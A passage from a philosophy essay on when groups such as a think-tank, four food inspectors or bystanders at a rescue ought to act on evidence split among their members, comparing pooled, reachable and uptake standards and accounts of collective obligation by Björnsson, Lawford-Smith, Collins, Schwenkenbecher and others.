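John and Eve could each have advised the other, and each was also the bystander who refuses to share. If we apply Kiesewetter's verdict on the bystander to them one at a time, Eve had no obligation to take emergency measures as long as John kept quiet, and John had none as long as Eve kept quiet. That seems right about each of them individually, but it is strange if we are asking about the two of them together, because each one's silence relieved the other of any obligation to act.

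The strangeness comes from treating a colleague's refusal as a fixed circumstance. For Jill, a bystander who won't talk is much like one who is out of earshot, because she can't do anything about either. But when a group includes both people, the refusal is something its own members are doing. Kiesewetter applies his formula only to single agents. If we apply it to a group, we should ask what evidence the group would have had if its members had looked for and shared information as they ought to. John and Eve would have had both findings in good time, and relative to those findings they ought to have raised the alarm.

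Michael Zimmerman, another perspectivist, makes a similar proposal about advice. He suggests that when Jill asks a colleague what she ought to do, she is asking what she will be obliged to do if *both* of them do as they should in the meantime. This works well if the colleague is helpful, but not if he knows the answer and just shrugs. Jill then knows that if they had both done as they should, she would be about to give B or C. So on this reading she knows that A is wrong, even though A is plainly what a conscientious doctor would give.

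If what a group ought to do depends on the evidence its members could have shared, knowing it may be useless to a member whose colleagues won't cooperate. I think the claim about the group isn't thereby false, because it answers a different question from a claim about what that member ought to do.

 

Kiesewetter's account also implies that an obligation can lapse. The evening before her decision, Jill ought to give C the next day. But if she sleeps instead of reading, at some point in the morning it becomes too late to learn anything, and from then on she ought to give A. Similarly, John and Eve's obligation to raise the alarm would have lapsed once they could no longer combine their findings in time, though they would still have failed to do what they earlier ought to have done.

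Recent work makes the connection with looking for evidence more explicit. Titz's book *Why Perspective Matters* offers a new explanation of how facts outside our perspective guide us when we deliberate or give advice. Titz followed it with an article, *A Zetetic Approach to Perspectivism* (2025). "Zetetic" means related to inquiry, and a zetetic approach, as Falbo explains in *The Zetetic*, studies the whole process by which people come to know things, not only the beliefs they end up with. For a group, that process includes who asks whom. *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s* (2025) argues that people who inquire together have special rights against each other, including a right to aid.

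Vollmer (2025), in *Inability, perspective, and the deliberative ought*, also starts from the question that a deliberating person asks. He defends the idea that an "ought" must guide, which is challenged by cases in which people do not know that they are unable to intend the option that looks best. He replies that "What ought I to do?" has presuppositions, and that when these are false, there is no particular option the person ought to take. If "What ought *we* to do?" presupposes that there is a "we" able to settle it, the question might have no answer for John and Eve as a pair, though it could still have one for the think-tank.

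### Three standards for a group

The debate about single agents suggests three standards for a group, although it does not itself set them out:

- On the *pooled standard*, a group ought to do whatever its members' pooled evidence best supports.
- On the *reachable standard*, only the reachable part of that evidence counts.
- On the *uptake standard*, only evidence that the group has already taken in counts, for instance because a member presented it at a meeting.

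Objectivism differs from all of these standards because it implies that John and Eve ought to have raised the alarm even if neither had ever studied anything. Unlike objectivism, the pooled standard can also require an alarm when there is no danger, because pooled evidence can mislead.

But the pooled standard has the same weakness as objectivism. Suppose two doctors on different wards each have half of the information that would identify Jill's cure. The phones are down, and one doctor has to treat her now. Their pooled evidence points to C, so on the pooled standard they ought to give C. The doctor at the bedside knows that the pooled evidence points to either B or C, and therefore knows that on this standard they ought not to give A, even though A is the only responsible choice. Kiesewetter makes this point against a later view of Judith Jarvis Thomson's, on which "ought" depends on what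 some human being could know. A doctor who held that view, and knew that a stranger somewhere had the answer, would have to gamble with the patient's life.

The uptake standard avoids this, but it lets people escape obligations by not listening. Fassio, in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration*, discusses an example of Errol Lord's in which a man is reading a magazine when his wife, ten feet away, tells him clearly that he has to pick up their son from school that day. He is too absorbed to process what she says, and nobody collects the boy on time. If his obligations depend only on what he has taken in, he had no obligation to go. Likewise, a company that sends all its safety warnings to a mailbox nobody opens would never be obliged to act on one.

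That leaves the reachable standard, which is close to Kiesewetter's view with a group in place of Jill. It gives the expected verdicts on Outbreak, the bedside doctor and the unread mailbox. But it has a technical problem, which Fassio raises for any view that counts evidence a person could get as well as evidence the person has. A person may be able to reach either of two facts but not both.

In Fassio's example, a doctor called Naoko has the results of two tests. The first result alone decisively supports cure X, the second alone decisively supports cure Y, and the two together decisively support cure Z. The patient is deteriorating, and Naoko has time to read only one of the results. Which cure ought she to prescribe?

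If the answer is Z, she has no way to discover it. She can't prescribe both X and Y, and the evidence doesn't leave her free to choose between them, because each result counts decisively against the cure that the other supports. Such cases can arise. Fassio describes a paramedic who is looking straight at a roll of bandage without noticing it. Its presence supports grabbing it, and her failure to notice it supports searching somewhere else, but the paramedic cannot know both facts at once.

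A more promising answer, which Fassio credits to an anonymous reviewer, starts with the evidence Naoko already has. If, given that evidence, she should read one of the results, both options stay open until she has read one, and then she should follow it. Fassio concedes that this handles Naoko's case rather well, but thinks it fails in others. Suppose the man at breakfast had good reason to listen to his wife. On this answer, what she said counts as evidence, but so does his awareness that he heard nothing from her. These two facts support opposite conclusions, and he cannot know both together.

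In a group, different members may already have the two results, and there may be time for only one message. The reviewer's answer still seems the right place to start. The members' present evidence supports certain ways of exchanging information, and the reachable evidence is whatever those ways would bring together. Which part of the pool is reachable therefore depends on how the members would go about collecting it.

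### Four clues

A numerical example shows how much the standards can differ. Four inspectors at a food factory each check a different aspect of a batch, and any of them can withdraw it from sale. Each batch has a 1% chance of being contaminated. Selling a contaminated batch causes a loss of 2 units, withdrawing a good one causes a loss of 1, and a correct decision causes no loss. If *p* is the probability of contamination, selling has an expected loss of 2*p* and withdrawing has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so withdrawing is better when *p* is above one third.

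On this occasion each inspector has found a clue that is five times as likely if the batch is contaminated as if it is not. The clues are independent once we know whether the batch is contaminated, so each one multiplies the odds of contamination, which start at 1 to 99, by five.

| Clues known | Odds of contamination | Probability | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% | sell |
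| 1 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% | sell |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20.2% | sell |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 55.8% | withdraw |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86.3% | withdraw |

On the pooled standard, the inspectors ought to withdraw the batch. On the uptake standard they ought to sell it, because nobody has reported anything and each inspector's own clue raises the probability of contamination to only 4.8%. For an objectivist, what they ought to do depends on whether the batch really is contaminated. Even given all four clues, there is a 13.7% chance that it is fine, in which case the inspectors objectively ought to sell it.

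The independence of the clues matters. If all four inspectors had heard the same rumour, they would have only one clue between them, and pooling would leave the probability at 4.8%.

Now suppose that an inspector can send a message to the other three, but those three stay silent whatever they have found. Nobody learns anything from their silence. Each recipient of the message knows of two clues, which give a probability of 20.2%, still too low to justify withdrawing the batch. The message therefore changes nobody's decision, and any effort spent sending it is wasted.

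The same is true of each inspector, so if all four are silent, each is doing the best he or she can, given what the others are doing. Yet if two had sent messages, the other two would each have known of three clues and would have withdrawn the batch.

### Regan's coordination cases

Utilitarians noticed this pattern well before anyone applied it to evidence. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, traces the basic case to Allan Gibbard. You and I can each do A or B. The outcome is the best possible if we both do B, much worse if we both do A, and terrible if we do different things. Dietz imagines two industrialists who each hold a stock of a chemical. Releasing both stocks would reverse global warming, but releasing only one would cause a far greater catastrophe.

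In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan discusses at length a version of the case in which two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not. If neither pushes, each has done the best thing available given what the other did. Neither has therefore acted wrongly under act utilitarianism, the view that each person should choose the act with the best consequences, even though they could have done much better together.

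Regan's remedy is to build a procedure for cooperating into the moral theory. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, outlines the procedure. Each agent should find out who else is willing to cooperate, and the willing agents should then do the best they can together, given how everyone else will behave. If Poof has already decided not to push, Whiff should recognise this and not push either.

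These cases differ from the inspectors' case in two ways. Whiff and Poof have enough information about the buttons, whereas each inspector knows only a quarter of what matters. Also, someone who pushes alone causes a disaster, while an inspector who sends a message alone wastes only the effort of sending it. An inspector therefore needs much less assurance about the others before it makes sense to send a message.

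Even so, the value of speaking depends on what the others will do. Hayward (2023) points out in *Doing Our Best* that their conduct partly depends on what they think they ought to do, so a moral agent cannot simply treat it as a given. Each message is likely to be worth sending if every inspector believes that clues ought to be reported, but reporting will be pointless if they all think it is.

In Outbreak, the think-tank's norm of sharing already met most of the requirements of Regan's remedy. Nobody had ever broken the norm, so John had good reason to expect that any colleague with a related finding would present it, and that his own finding would be useful to that colleague. His position therefore differed from that of an inspector who knows that the other three will stay silent.

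Dietz uses Gibbard's case to argue that the two agents together ought to do B, even if each is so stubborn that neither should do B alone. But he says he is concerned with what groups have reason to do given the facts, and he mostly ignores cases in which people don't know them. In *What Are We to Do?*, Mellor and Shea reach a similar conclusion about two surgeons, Slice and Patch. A patient needs one to cut and the other to sew, and will die in agony if only one does their part. Each knows that the other is going to play golf, so neither ought to start, but together they ought to operate.

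For Mellor and Shea, the value of a joint option depends on its *expected* outcome. Whose expectations count makes no difference for Slice and Patch, who both know the relevant facts, but it does for the inspectors. Relative to any one inspector's evidence, withdrawing the batch has a worse expected outcome than selling it, but relative to their pooled evidence it has a much better one. Someone who accepts that there are joint obligations therefore still has to choose between the three standards.

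### What a message is worth

Whether the four clues were reachable depends on what it would have cost to collect them. Suppose the factory is considering a rule that any inspector who finds a clue must report it to the other three. The value of this rule depends on how often inspectors find clues. Suppose each inspector finds one with probability 0.5 if the batch is contaminated and 0.1 if it is not, so that a clue is five times as likely under contamination, as before.

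Under the rule, an inspector who says nothing has found nothing. This silence is weak evidence that the batch is fine, because it multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Three reports and one silence give a 41.2% probability of contamination, rather than the 55.8% in the table, but this is still above one third. Two reports and two silences give only 7.2%. So the inspectors should withdraw the batch when at least three of them report a clue.

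Out of 10,000 batches, about 100 are contaminated. At least three inspectors find clues in 31.25% of those, so the rule catches about 31 and saves 62.5 units. Three or more clues also turn up in 0.37% of the 9,900 good batches, leading to about 37 needless withdrawals that lose 36.6 units. Without the rule, no inspector would withdraw a batch, since one clue is never enough. The rule therefore gains 25.9 units in total, or about 0.0026 per batch.

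An inspector finds a clue with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.104, so four inspectors send an average of 0.416 messages per batch. The rule is therefore worth following only if a message costs less than 0.0026 / 0.416, or about 0.006. If messages cost more than that, the factory is better off without the rule, even though it will sell some batches that its inspectors together had enough evidence to stop.

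The pooled and reachable standards give different results when a message costs more than this. Suppose a message costs 0.01 and all four inspectors happen to have clues. They are obligated to withdraw the batch under the pooled standard but not under the reachable standard, because collecting the clues was not worth the cost.

But *worth the cost* by whose estimate? The figure of 0.006 is for somebody who knows nothing yet about the batch. An inspector who has just found a clue has better reason to want the rule followed this time, and somebody who could see all four clues would have far better reason still:

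| What the person estimating knows | Highest price at which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this batch | 0.006 per message |
| That one particular inspector has a clue | 0.016 per message |
| That all four inspectors have clues | 0.40 per message |

The last estimate relies on hindsight. If we used it, almost any decisive evidence would count as reachable, and the reachable standard would turn into the pooled standard. We would also repeat the mistake about Jill's former colleague by holding people to information they had no reason to look for. The right figure for a factory deciding on a general rule is 0.006, but 0.016 seems fairer for an inspector who has a clue. If the rule's burden is 0.01, then, the factory could reasonably decline to adopt it, and an inspector who found a clue could still reasonably wish the factory had adopted it.

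The amount of messaging a group needs also depends on how it is organised. If three inspectors report to a fourth who makes the decision, the fourth never needs to send anything. The average falls to 0.312 messages per batch, and reporting is worthwhile at up to about 0.0083 per message. A group can thus bring more evidence within reach by arranging its work better, without anyone learning anything new.

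If the group ought to adopt the best arrangement, it may have to search a very large number of them. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed, studies how to find the best arrangement for people who share a goal but have different information. Each member needs a rule for what to do given what he or she observes, and the best arrangement is the combination of rules with the best expected result. The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of members and the number of things each can observe. If four members can each observe any of 20 things and must choose between two actions, there are 2 to the power of 80 combinations, or about a million billion billion.

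In the 1980s, John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans showed that finding the best sharing rule is NP-hard even for two members who each act once. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If an "ought" has to be able to guide the agents it applies to, a large group can hardly be obliged to follow the best sharing rule when it has no practical way of finding it. It can still be obliged to follow a decent rule that it already has, as the think-tank did.

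## Whether a group can bear an obligation at all

The pooled, reachable and uptake standards all assume that a group can have obligations. Two principles make this doubtful. The agency principle, as Björnsson states it, is that only moral agents have obligations. The ability principle, "ought implies can", is that nobody has an obligation to do what they cannot do.

An organised group such as the think-tank in Outbreak is plausibly a group agent, so it seems to satisfy the agency principle. It could also have issued a warning, though it had no idea there was anything to warn about. John and Eve as a pair have a weaker case for agency, since the only agents present are the two individuals. Their case for ability may be stronger, because two people can do many things together that neither can do alone. But it is unclear whether they *can* do something when neither knows it is needed.

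### Three adults and a lifeboat

A case of Björnsson's shows what we would lose by denying that unorganised groups can have obligations, even though that would be the easiest response. Fifteen children are playing on air mattresses near a beach when the wind turns and starts carrying them out to sea. Three adults are there, each with a child of her own in the water. Each could swim out now and save one child, or any two of them could launch a lifeboat and pick up all fifteen. All three adults realise this at once.

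It is natural to say that the three adults ought to save all the children. This can't mean that each adult ought to save them all, because none could do it alone. It also can't mean that each ought to help save them all. Suppose all three are secretly racist and would refuse to rescue the other twelve children. Because the other two would refuse, no adult is able to help save everyone, so none is obligated to. Yet the three of them surely still ought to save all the children, despite their prejudice.

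Björnsson has two objections to reading the claim as saying that each ought to help *if that would make a difference*. First, someone alone on the beach would have this conditional obligation too, and we don't conclude that she ought to save fifteen children. Second, when the three racists each swim out to their own child, none of them violates the conditional obligation, because none could have made a difference, but together they have plainly failed to do what they ought to have done.

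These adults know everything relevant. In another version, the boat looks leaky and hard to handle, and they are unsure whether a rescue would succeed, though in fact it would. If it failed, each would have lost the chance to save her own child. Björnsson assumes that each parent's duty to her own child outweighs the mere possibility of saving everyone, and on that assumption it no longer seems true that the three ought to save all the children. They are still able to, but they don't know it. He concludes that we can't demand an action of a group unless we can demand that its members act and react in ways that would lead to it.

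### Groups that can make decisions

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, accepts that a group can have obligations, provided it has at least an informal decision procedure. In her main example, the four men who make up a furniture-removal company drop a piano on a child, and lifting the piano takes all four of them. The company ought to lift the piano, and it can, because each man can take a share of the weight.

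She contrasts this with the claim that the German army could have overthrown Hitler. The army had weapons, training and access to him. But any soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informer and been killed. No soldier could realistically have done his part, so on her account the army was unable to overthrow Hitler and therefore had no obligation to do so.

Each removal man ought to take a share of the weight suited to his strength, unless he reasonably believes that one of the others won't. Where a task needs only some of the members, each ought to contribute unless he reasonably believes that enough others will. Every member can therefore meet his own obligation while the company fails to meet its own, which is why she thinks a group can be to blame when no member is. She adds that people have no obligation to do what they reasonably don't know about. For example,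 a man who has no way of knowing that a child is drowning in his swimming pool has no obligation to rescue the child.

Suppose the company flees and four strangers come across the trapped child. Lawford-Smith thinks it would be good if they lifted the piano, and each may have a reason to get the others together, but there is not yet a group that could have the obligation. Blomberg and Petersson report a later argument of hers for the same conclusion. She argues that having the relevant ability requires being able to try, and that only a single agent, whether a person or an organised group, can try. If this is right, a group that isn't an agent also lacks the ability, so the two principles are closely connected.

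In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins rejects that connection. A pianist and a flautist who have never met are able to play a duet together. Similarly, a mob may be able to storm the Capitol even though no rioter could do it alone or make the others act at the right moment. The mob would keep this ability if different rioters took over different parts, and the ability explains what happened better than a long list of what each rioter could do.

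Collins argues that obligations are different because they exist to guide action, and only something that can make decisions can follow guidance. She concludes that humanity can probably alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so. Individual people and states may still have obligations to contribute. She restricts this argument to very large groups, so it doesn't directly apply to John and Eve.

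Her book *Group Duties* covers groups of every size. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, describes its classification:

- A *collective* has a decision procedure for the whole group. This can be as informal as friends at a beach talking until they agree on where to have lunch. A collective can have duties of its own.
- A *coalition* has no such procedure, but its members share a goal, believe that the others share it, and are willing to respond to what the others do. Only the members have duties, which include duties to coordinate with each other.
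- A *combination* is any other group. Its members can also have duties to coordinate, but each has to work out the best response to what the others are likely to do.

Schwenkenbecher thinks these boundaries are too thin to matter so much morally. Her friend Jane once fell badly on a ride, and Schwenkenbecher and another rider, Alice, immediately divided up the work of helping. Under these boundaries, the two would have been a coalition with no duty to help Jane if they had used only glances, but they became a collective with that duty as soon as one told the other to hold the horses. Schwenkenbecher argues that what each rider could know about the accident and about the other rider matters more than which kind of group they were.

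Collins could reply that a few words often make a large moral difference, as when someone makes a promise. But a promise creates a new reason to act, whereas Alice and Schwenkenbecher had the same reason to help Jane before either spoke. The objection also seems strong in Outbreak, where one conversation could have turned John and Eve into a collective.

### Groups with no organisation

Some philosophers hold that a group without a decision procedure can have obligations, but they explain this in different ways. Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, describes two people whose office roof is starting to collapse. The person who needs to know can be reached only by email. One of the two can describe the damage but can't use email, and the other is good with computers but knows nothing about roofs. Wringe thinks they have a shared obligation to send a warning, and that this explains why one ought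 to dictate and the other to type. If they swapped skills, they would also swap these individual obligations, but the obligation to send the warning would stay the same. He takes this to show that the shared obligation is more basic.

Wringe responds to the agency principle by arguing that an obligation to act requires only that its bearer be *capable* of action, and that a group that could become an agent is capable of it. He rejects the view that such a group has only potential obligations, because a member could then reduce his own moral burden, without doing anything wrong, by making sure the group never became an agent. This is a good point about Outbreak, since John and Eve's silence kept them from working as a pair.

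Björnsson doubts that capacity alone is enough to obligate a group. We normally think that agents have no obligation to respond to something if, through no fault of their own, they have no beliefs about it. The adults on the beach all have the right beliefs, but an unorganised group doesn't seem to have any beliefs of its own. He therefore thinks that the group's obligation rests on what we can demand of its members. On his version of this view, a group ought to do something only if its members would *ensure* that the group does it by meeting those demands.

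Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, also starts from the members. The bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula could kill him if they acted together, but they are under surveillance and can't conspire. No guard has an obligation to strike first, since none can be confident that the others will join in and a failed attempt would be disastrous for him. Still, Aas thinks that the guards as a group ought to kill Caligula, and that each ought to be ready to join in. More generally, a group ought to do something if and only if:

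1. Its members ought to be prepared to do their parts if they become sufficiently certain that enough others will do theirs.
2. If the members are prepared in this way, the group is likely enough to do it.

Aas applies the agency principle in reverse. Since anything that can act is an agent, we can start by asking whether a group can act, rather than whether it is an agent. Suppose some people on a beach frantically looked for a way to rescue a drowning swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. It seems true that *they tried to save her*, but no individual did, because each knew that this was impossible alone and tried only to help. So, contrary to Lawford-Smith's later argument, unorganised groups apparently can try to do things.

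Schwenkenbecher (2019) holds in *Collective Moral Obligations* that people can have an obligation jointly without forming a further agent. She imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a red button. If both press, a person pinned under a log elsewhere will go free. If neither does, that person will probably die. The two can't communicate, but each knows the other has been given the same information. Each ought to press, and neither should wait for evidence that the other will.

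They reach this conclusion by *we-reasoning*, her term for asking what would be best for them to do together and then working out their own parts. On her account, people jointly have an obligation if each of them, when conscientious, has reason to believe that a joint option is morally best, to consider it, and to work out his or her own part from it. They must also be able to carry it out together, and have no overriding obligations or undue burdens.

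Blomberg and Petersson agree that this kind of reasoning is important, and illustrate it with a fire. Agnetha and Benny, who can't communicate, approach a burning building from opposite sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. Saving anyone in a room requires both Agnetha and Benny to go there. If each asks "What ought I to do?", the answer depends on where the other will go, which depends on how the other answers the same question. If each instead asks "What ought *we* to do?", they can immediately answer that they ought to save the two children.

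For Blomberg and Petersson, people have an obligation together when three conditions hold:

1. The action brings about the morally best available outcome.
2. They are jointly able to do it in the circumstances.
3. Each has the capacity, in that situation, to take the group's point of view, reason about what they ought to do together, and identify the action as an option.

Unlike Schwenkenbecher, Blomberg and Petersson require only the capacity for we-reasoning, not a reason to use it. If Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to enter the right room, we-reasoning would be pointless, but they would still fail to meet an obligation if they left the two children to die. In Blomberg and Petersson's view, one person's unwillingness takes away the other's opportunity to do his or her part, but not their joint ability. They compare this to someone who is reluctant to start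 a project today because she expects to abandon it tomorrow, but who is still able to carry it out.

### Doing what nobody knows to be needed

In most of these examples, the members can see the problem, and the difficulty is getting them to act together. When the evidence is split among the members, it also matters what we mean by saying they "can" act.

Suppose a safe with a four-digit code contains a medicine that someone urgently needs. One person knows the first two digits and another knows the last two. Either of them is physically able to enter the right code, but neither knows it, since each has 100 possibilities left. They can find it out by talking to each other. Even without talking, either could try all 100 possibilities in a little over eight minutes, at five seconds a try.

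Now suppose these people are in different buildings with no phone, and the patient has only a minute. The right sequence is still available to them, but they can't discover it in time. Anyone who agrees with Björnsson about the leaky boat should deny that they ought to open the safe. But requiring them to know the code already would be too strict, since someone who has forgotten a code but has it written down in a drawer can still open the safe. The right requirement seems to be that they can find out the code in time.

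Outbreak is a harder case than this, because people with half a code know that there is a safe and what they are missing, while John and Eve did not know that there was anything to find out. But the think-tank's norms required them to present relevant findings whether or not they suspected an emergency, so they could have discovered the danger by doing what they already ought to have done. It might even have been enough for one of them to speak, since Eve would have had both findings if John had presented his.

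On Collins's and Lawford-Smith's accounts, only the think-tank could have had the obligation. Speaking at a meeting is very different from plotting a coup among informers, so on Lawford-Smith's account the think-tank was able to raise the alarm. Its members also had no belief that would release them from doing their part. John could not reasonably believe that enough others would speak, because he had no idea what would be enough. On Collins's account, John and Eve were at most a coalition until they talked, so any duties they had outside the think-tank were individual.

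Wringe's account most readily gives the pair an obligation, because they could easily have become an agent, and he allows that people may not see how they need to collaborate. But both people in the office can see that the roof is coming down. If obligations don't require this awareness or something in its place, any two strangers whose knowledge happens to fit together could have obligations that neither could ever discover. So Wringe's account also needs to require that members can find out that there is a problem, a condition John and Eve would meet.

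Aas's account has a different gap. John and Eve may well have been prepared to fight an outbreak if others would, but they did nothing because they didn't know one was coming. Readiness to act therefore doesn't satisfy his second condition unless it includes readiness to share information. Aas says something similar about the German army: if officers couldn't tell each other they were willing to act against Hitler, but could have removed the obstacle, they ought to have been ready to remove it. He argues that anyone who ought to be willing to do something ought also to be willing to take the only available means to it.

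But in his illustration of this principle, the customer who ought to be willing to pay in cash *knew* before ordering that the restaurant took only cash. John didn't know that presenting his result was a means of stopping an outbreak, though he did know that presenting results was how the think-tank guarded against outbreaks in general, which is probably enough. If so, Aas can say that the pair ought to have raised the alarm.

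Björnsson's version gives the same verdict if we can demand that each scientist care enough about the three diseases to share a relevant finding. If both had cared that much, they would plausibly have raised the alarm in time. Unlike the parents with the leaky boat, neither scientist had anything important to lose by cooperating.

For Schwenkenbecher, the answer depends on how we understand "when conscientious". She says there may be no joint obligation while somebody blamelessly lacks evidence that a joint action is best, but another person can create one by supplying that evidence. If we test John and Eve one at a time, holding the other's silence fixed, neither has reason to think that they should raise the alarm, so they have no joint obligation. If we instead suppose that both are conscientious, they share their findings and both have reason to raise the alarm. Schwenkenbecher thinks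 people who may need to act together ought to give each other relevant evidence, which is a good reason to test John and Eve together.

Blomberg and Petersson reject the one-at-a-time approach in the fire case, where they refuse to treat Benny's unwillingness as a fixed part of Agnetha's circumstances. It would be odd to take this view of his unwillingness to enter a room but not of his unwillingness to answer a question. They also require that the members know, or be able to figure out, that they can perform the act together. John and Eve could have figured this out by talking, but two scientists on different continents who had never heard of each other could not, so on this account the scientists would have no joint obligation.

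### A formal argument for irreducibility

In *The Irreducibility of Collective Obligations* (2020), Allard Tamminga and Frank Hindriks develop a formal language for describing what individuals and groups can and ought to do, and use it to argue that collective obligations are irreducible. Roughly, a group or an individual ought to bring about a result if all of their best options guarantee it.

Suppose two workers can stop a gas leak by turning either of two valves, and each valve takes both workers to turn. Their two best options together are to go to the first valve or to go to the second. Both options stop the leak, so the workers together ought to stop it. But neither worker alone can guarantee that the leak stops, and neither is obligated to choose one valve over the other. The obligation they have together therefore doesn't consist of an obligation on either worker, considered alone,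 to stop the leak.

Tamminga and Hindriks do think it follows that each worker has a *member obligation* to help ensure that the group does what it ought to do. They conclude only that we can't derive the group's obligation from what each person ought to do, considered apart from the group. Someone like Björnsson can accept this and still hold that demands on individuals, including demands to cooperate, explain why the group has its obligation.

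Their argument also concerns what groups can do, not what their members know, so applying it to Outbreak takes another step. Suppose John's and Eve's findings can each be positive or negative, and an alarm is called for only if both are positive. Eve decides whether to raise it. If she knows only her own finding, she can follow one of four rules: always raise the alarm, never raise it, raise it when her finding is positive, or raise it when her finding is negative. Each rule gives the wrong result for at least one of the four combinations of findings.

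If John can tell Eve his finding first, she can also follow the rule "raise the alarm exactly when both findings are positive", which is right in all four cases. So whether the pair can respond correctly to its pooled evidence depends on whether we count John's message among its options. We should count it in Outbreak, because he could have spoken at any of the meetings. If he and Eve had no way to reach each other, she could still raise the alarm, but it would take luck for her to raise it exactly when it was needed.

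## Whether the group's obligation is only each member's duty to share or to ask

John and Eve could have responded to their pooled evidence because either of them could have spoken at a meeting. It is tempting to conclude that speaking was all they ever had to do. Call this the *reductive thesis*. Whenever a group ought to have acted on evidence split among its members, and did not:

1. some member ought to have shared something, or asked for something, and didn't; and
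2. the group's obligation was nothing over and above such duties of its members.

Someone can accept the first claim but reject the second. Suppose that whenever a bank loses a customer's deposit, some clerk has made a mistake. The bank, rather than the clerk, still owes the customer the money.

Taken literally, the thesis that a group's obligation is only each member's duty to share or to ask is too narrow, because sharing a finding does not by itself stop an epidemic. De Haan points out that even if John had told Eve his result, she might have failed to draw the conclusion. A defender of the thesis should therefore add that members ought to think about what they hear and act on it. This seems fair, because these are still duties of individuals.

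The thesis would also help the philosophers whom de Haan calls "conservatives". They want to explain what an unorganised group ought to do entirely by what its members ought to do, so that they can keep the agency principle and the ability principle.

### What the two duties require

De Haan's duty of exchange covers *potentially* relevant information and applies "in certain circumstances". Because the information need only be potentially relevant, John had the duty whether or not he knew what his finding would be useful for. It was enough that he had a role in a group with a weighty goal, that the finding was about one of the group's three diseases, and that he had several chances to present it. The phrase "in certain circumstances" allows for limits, such as the effort of sending a message, the time it takes to read one, and promises of secrecy.

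The duty of inquiry starts from a gap in what one knows. Schwenkenbecher takes her examples from Gideon Rosen, who says people ought to look around, reflect, take notes and seek advice. Rosen thinks nobody could write these requirements down as a code, and suggests asking what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. A prudent person looks into something because of a warning sign or because it is their job, and stops when further effort is out of proportion to the danger. The duty of exchange is easier to notice, since people usually know what they have found out and often don't know what they are missing.

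According to de Haan, John and Eve broke the first duty but not the second. He argues that neither could have been aware of the coming outbreak, so it is hard to see how either could have had an all-things-considered duty to find out whether the think-tank's inaction was wrong. But a duty to check does not seem to require a warning sign, since a pilot ought to go through a checklist before take-off even when nothing suggests a fault.

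The think-tank's unbroken norm of sharing provides a better reason, because it let John reasonably take Eve's silence to mean that she had nothing to report. John knew that he was breaking the norm himself, but it may be too much to expect him to infer that Eve might be doing the same. If the think-tank had had no such norm, or if Eve had been known for secrecy, John might well have had a duty to ask her. A member's duty to ask therefore depends on how reliably the others volunteer what they know.

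Schwenkenbecher adds that these duties can concern what *other people* know. Suppose it takes two passers-by to rescue a child from a pond. One of them can't defend doing nothing by saying she thought the other hadn't noticed the child, since she could have pointed the child out. In another of her examples, two friends want to go to a concert together, and one texts the other the time and place. The other reads the text but doesn't reply. Both now know where the concert is, but the sender doesn't know that the friend knows, and may stay at home. So the duty of exchange sometimes includes a duty to confirm receipt.

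### How a duty to tell creates a duty to treat

Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, show how one person's duty can give rise to another's. In their example, Uma is a physician who doesn't know that her neighbour Sam is ill, so she has no obligation to treat him. Once Sam's daughter Ann tells her, she is obligated to treat him.

In their formal model, a *history* is a complete sequence of events, and each agent observes only some of those events. Every history has a value. An action is *good* at a given moment if it is part of all the best histories still possible at that moment. An agent is obligated to perform the action only if the agent *knows* that it is good, which they write as KG(a). For the agent to know this, the action must be good in every history the agent can't rule out.

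For Sam's illness, they choose these values:

| | Uma treats Sam | Uma does not treat Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

It is better for Uma to treat Sam if he is ill, but better to leave him alone if he is well, because she would embarrass herself by offering to treat a healthy man. Before Ann's visit, Uma doesn't know whether Sam is ill, so she doesn't know that treating him is good. Ann never lies about such things, so Uma can rule out that he is well once she has Ann's message.

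Ann's own obligation comes earlier. She knows that Sam is ill and that Uma doesn't know it. The best continuations all include treatment, and Uma will treat Sam only if somebody tells her he is ill, so in all of them Ann tells her. Ann therefore ought to tell Uma, and once she has, Uma ought to treat Sam.

This reasoning assumes that Uma will treat Sam if she knows he is ill and that Ann's message is reliable. Pacuit and colleagues derive both assumptions from what they call common knowledge of ethicality, which means that everyone ranks the histories in the same way and acts accordingly, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without it, either obligation can vanish. Ann has no duty to tell Uma if she has good reason to believe that Uma would do nothing, and Uma has no duty to treat Sam if she has good reason to believe that Ann always lies about his health.

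Learning more can't remove an obligation of this kind, because it only rules out histories, and an action that is good in all of them is good in any that remain. But people do lose obligations by learning more. In another example, Uma is about to inject a hospital patient with the drug that usually works best, and doesn't know that the patient is allergic to it. Nurse Rebecca knows about the allergy and sees what Uma is about to do. For such cases Pacuit and colleagues introduce a *default* obligation, which requires only that the action be good in the most plausible of the histories the agent can't rule out. Patients don't usually have this allergy, so Uma has a default obligation to give the usual drug. Rebecca ought to tell her about the allergy, and when she does, Uma loses that obligation and acquires one to give the alternative drug.

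These examples fit the reductive thesis well. Ann ought to tell, Uma ought to treat, and there seems to be no need for a further joint obligation. But Ann and Rebecca both know exactly why their information matters, whereas John didn't know why his did.

In Outbreak, the model gives John no duty to speak. In some of the histories he can't rule out, Eve has found the other half of the evidence. In many others she has found nothing, and the best continuations of those need not include his presentation. He doesn't even have a default obligation, because histories with a hidden danger are unusual. We could fix this by weighing the histories by their probability, as in the four-clue example. A finding can then be worth sharing even if it will probably make no difference. This seems better than treating any breach of the think-tank's norm as a loss in itself, since the norm exists only because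 findings sometimes turn out to matter.

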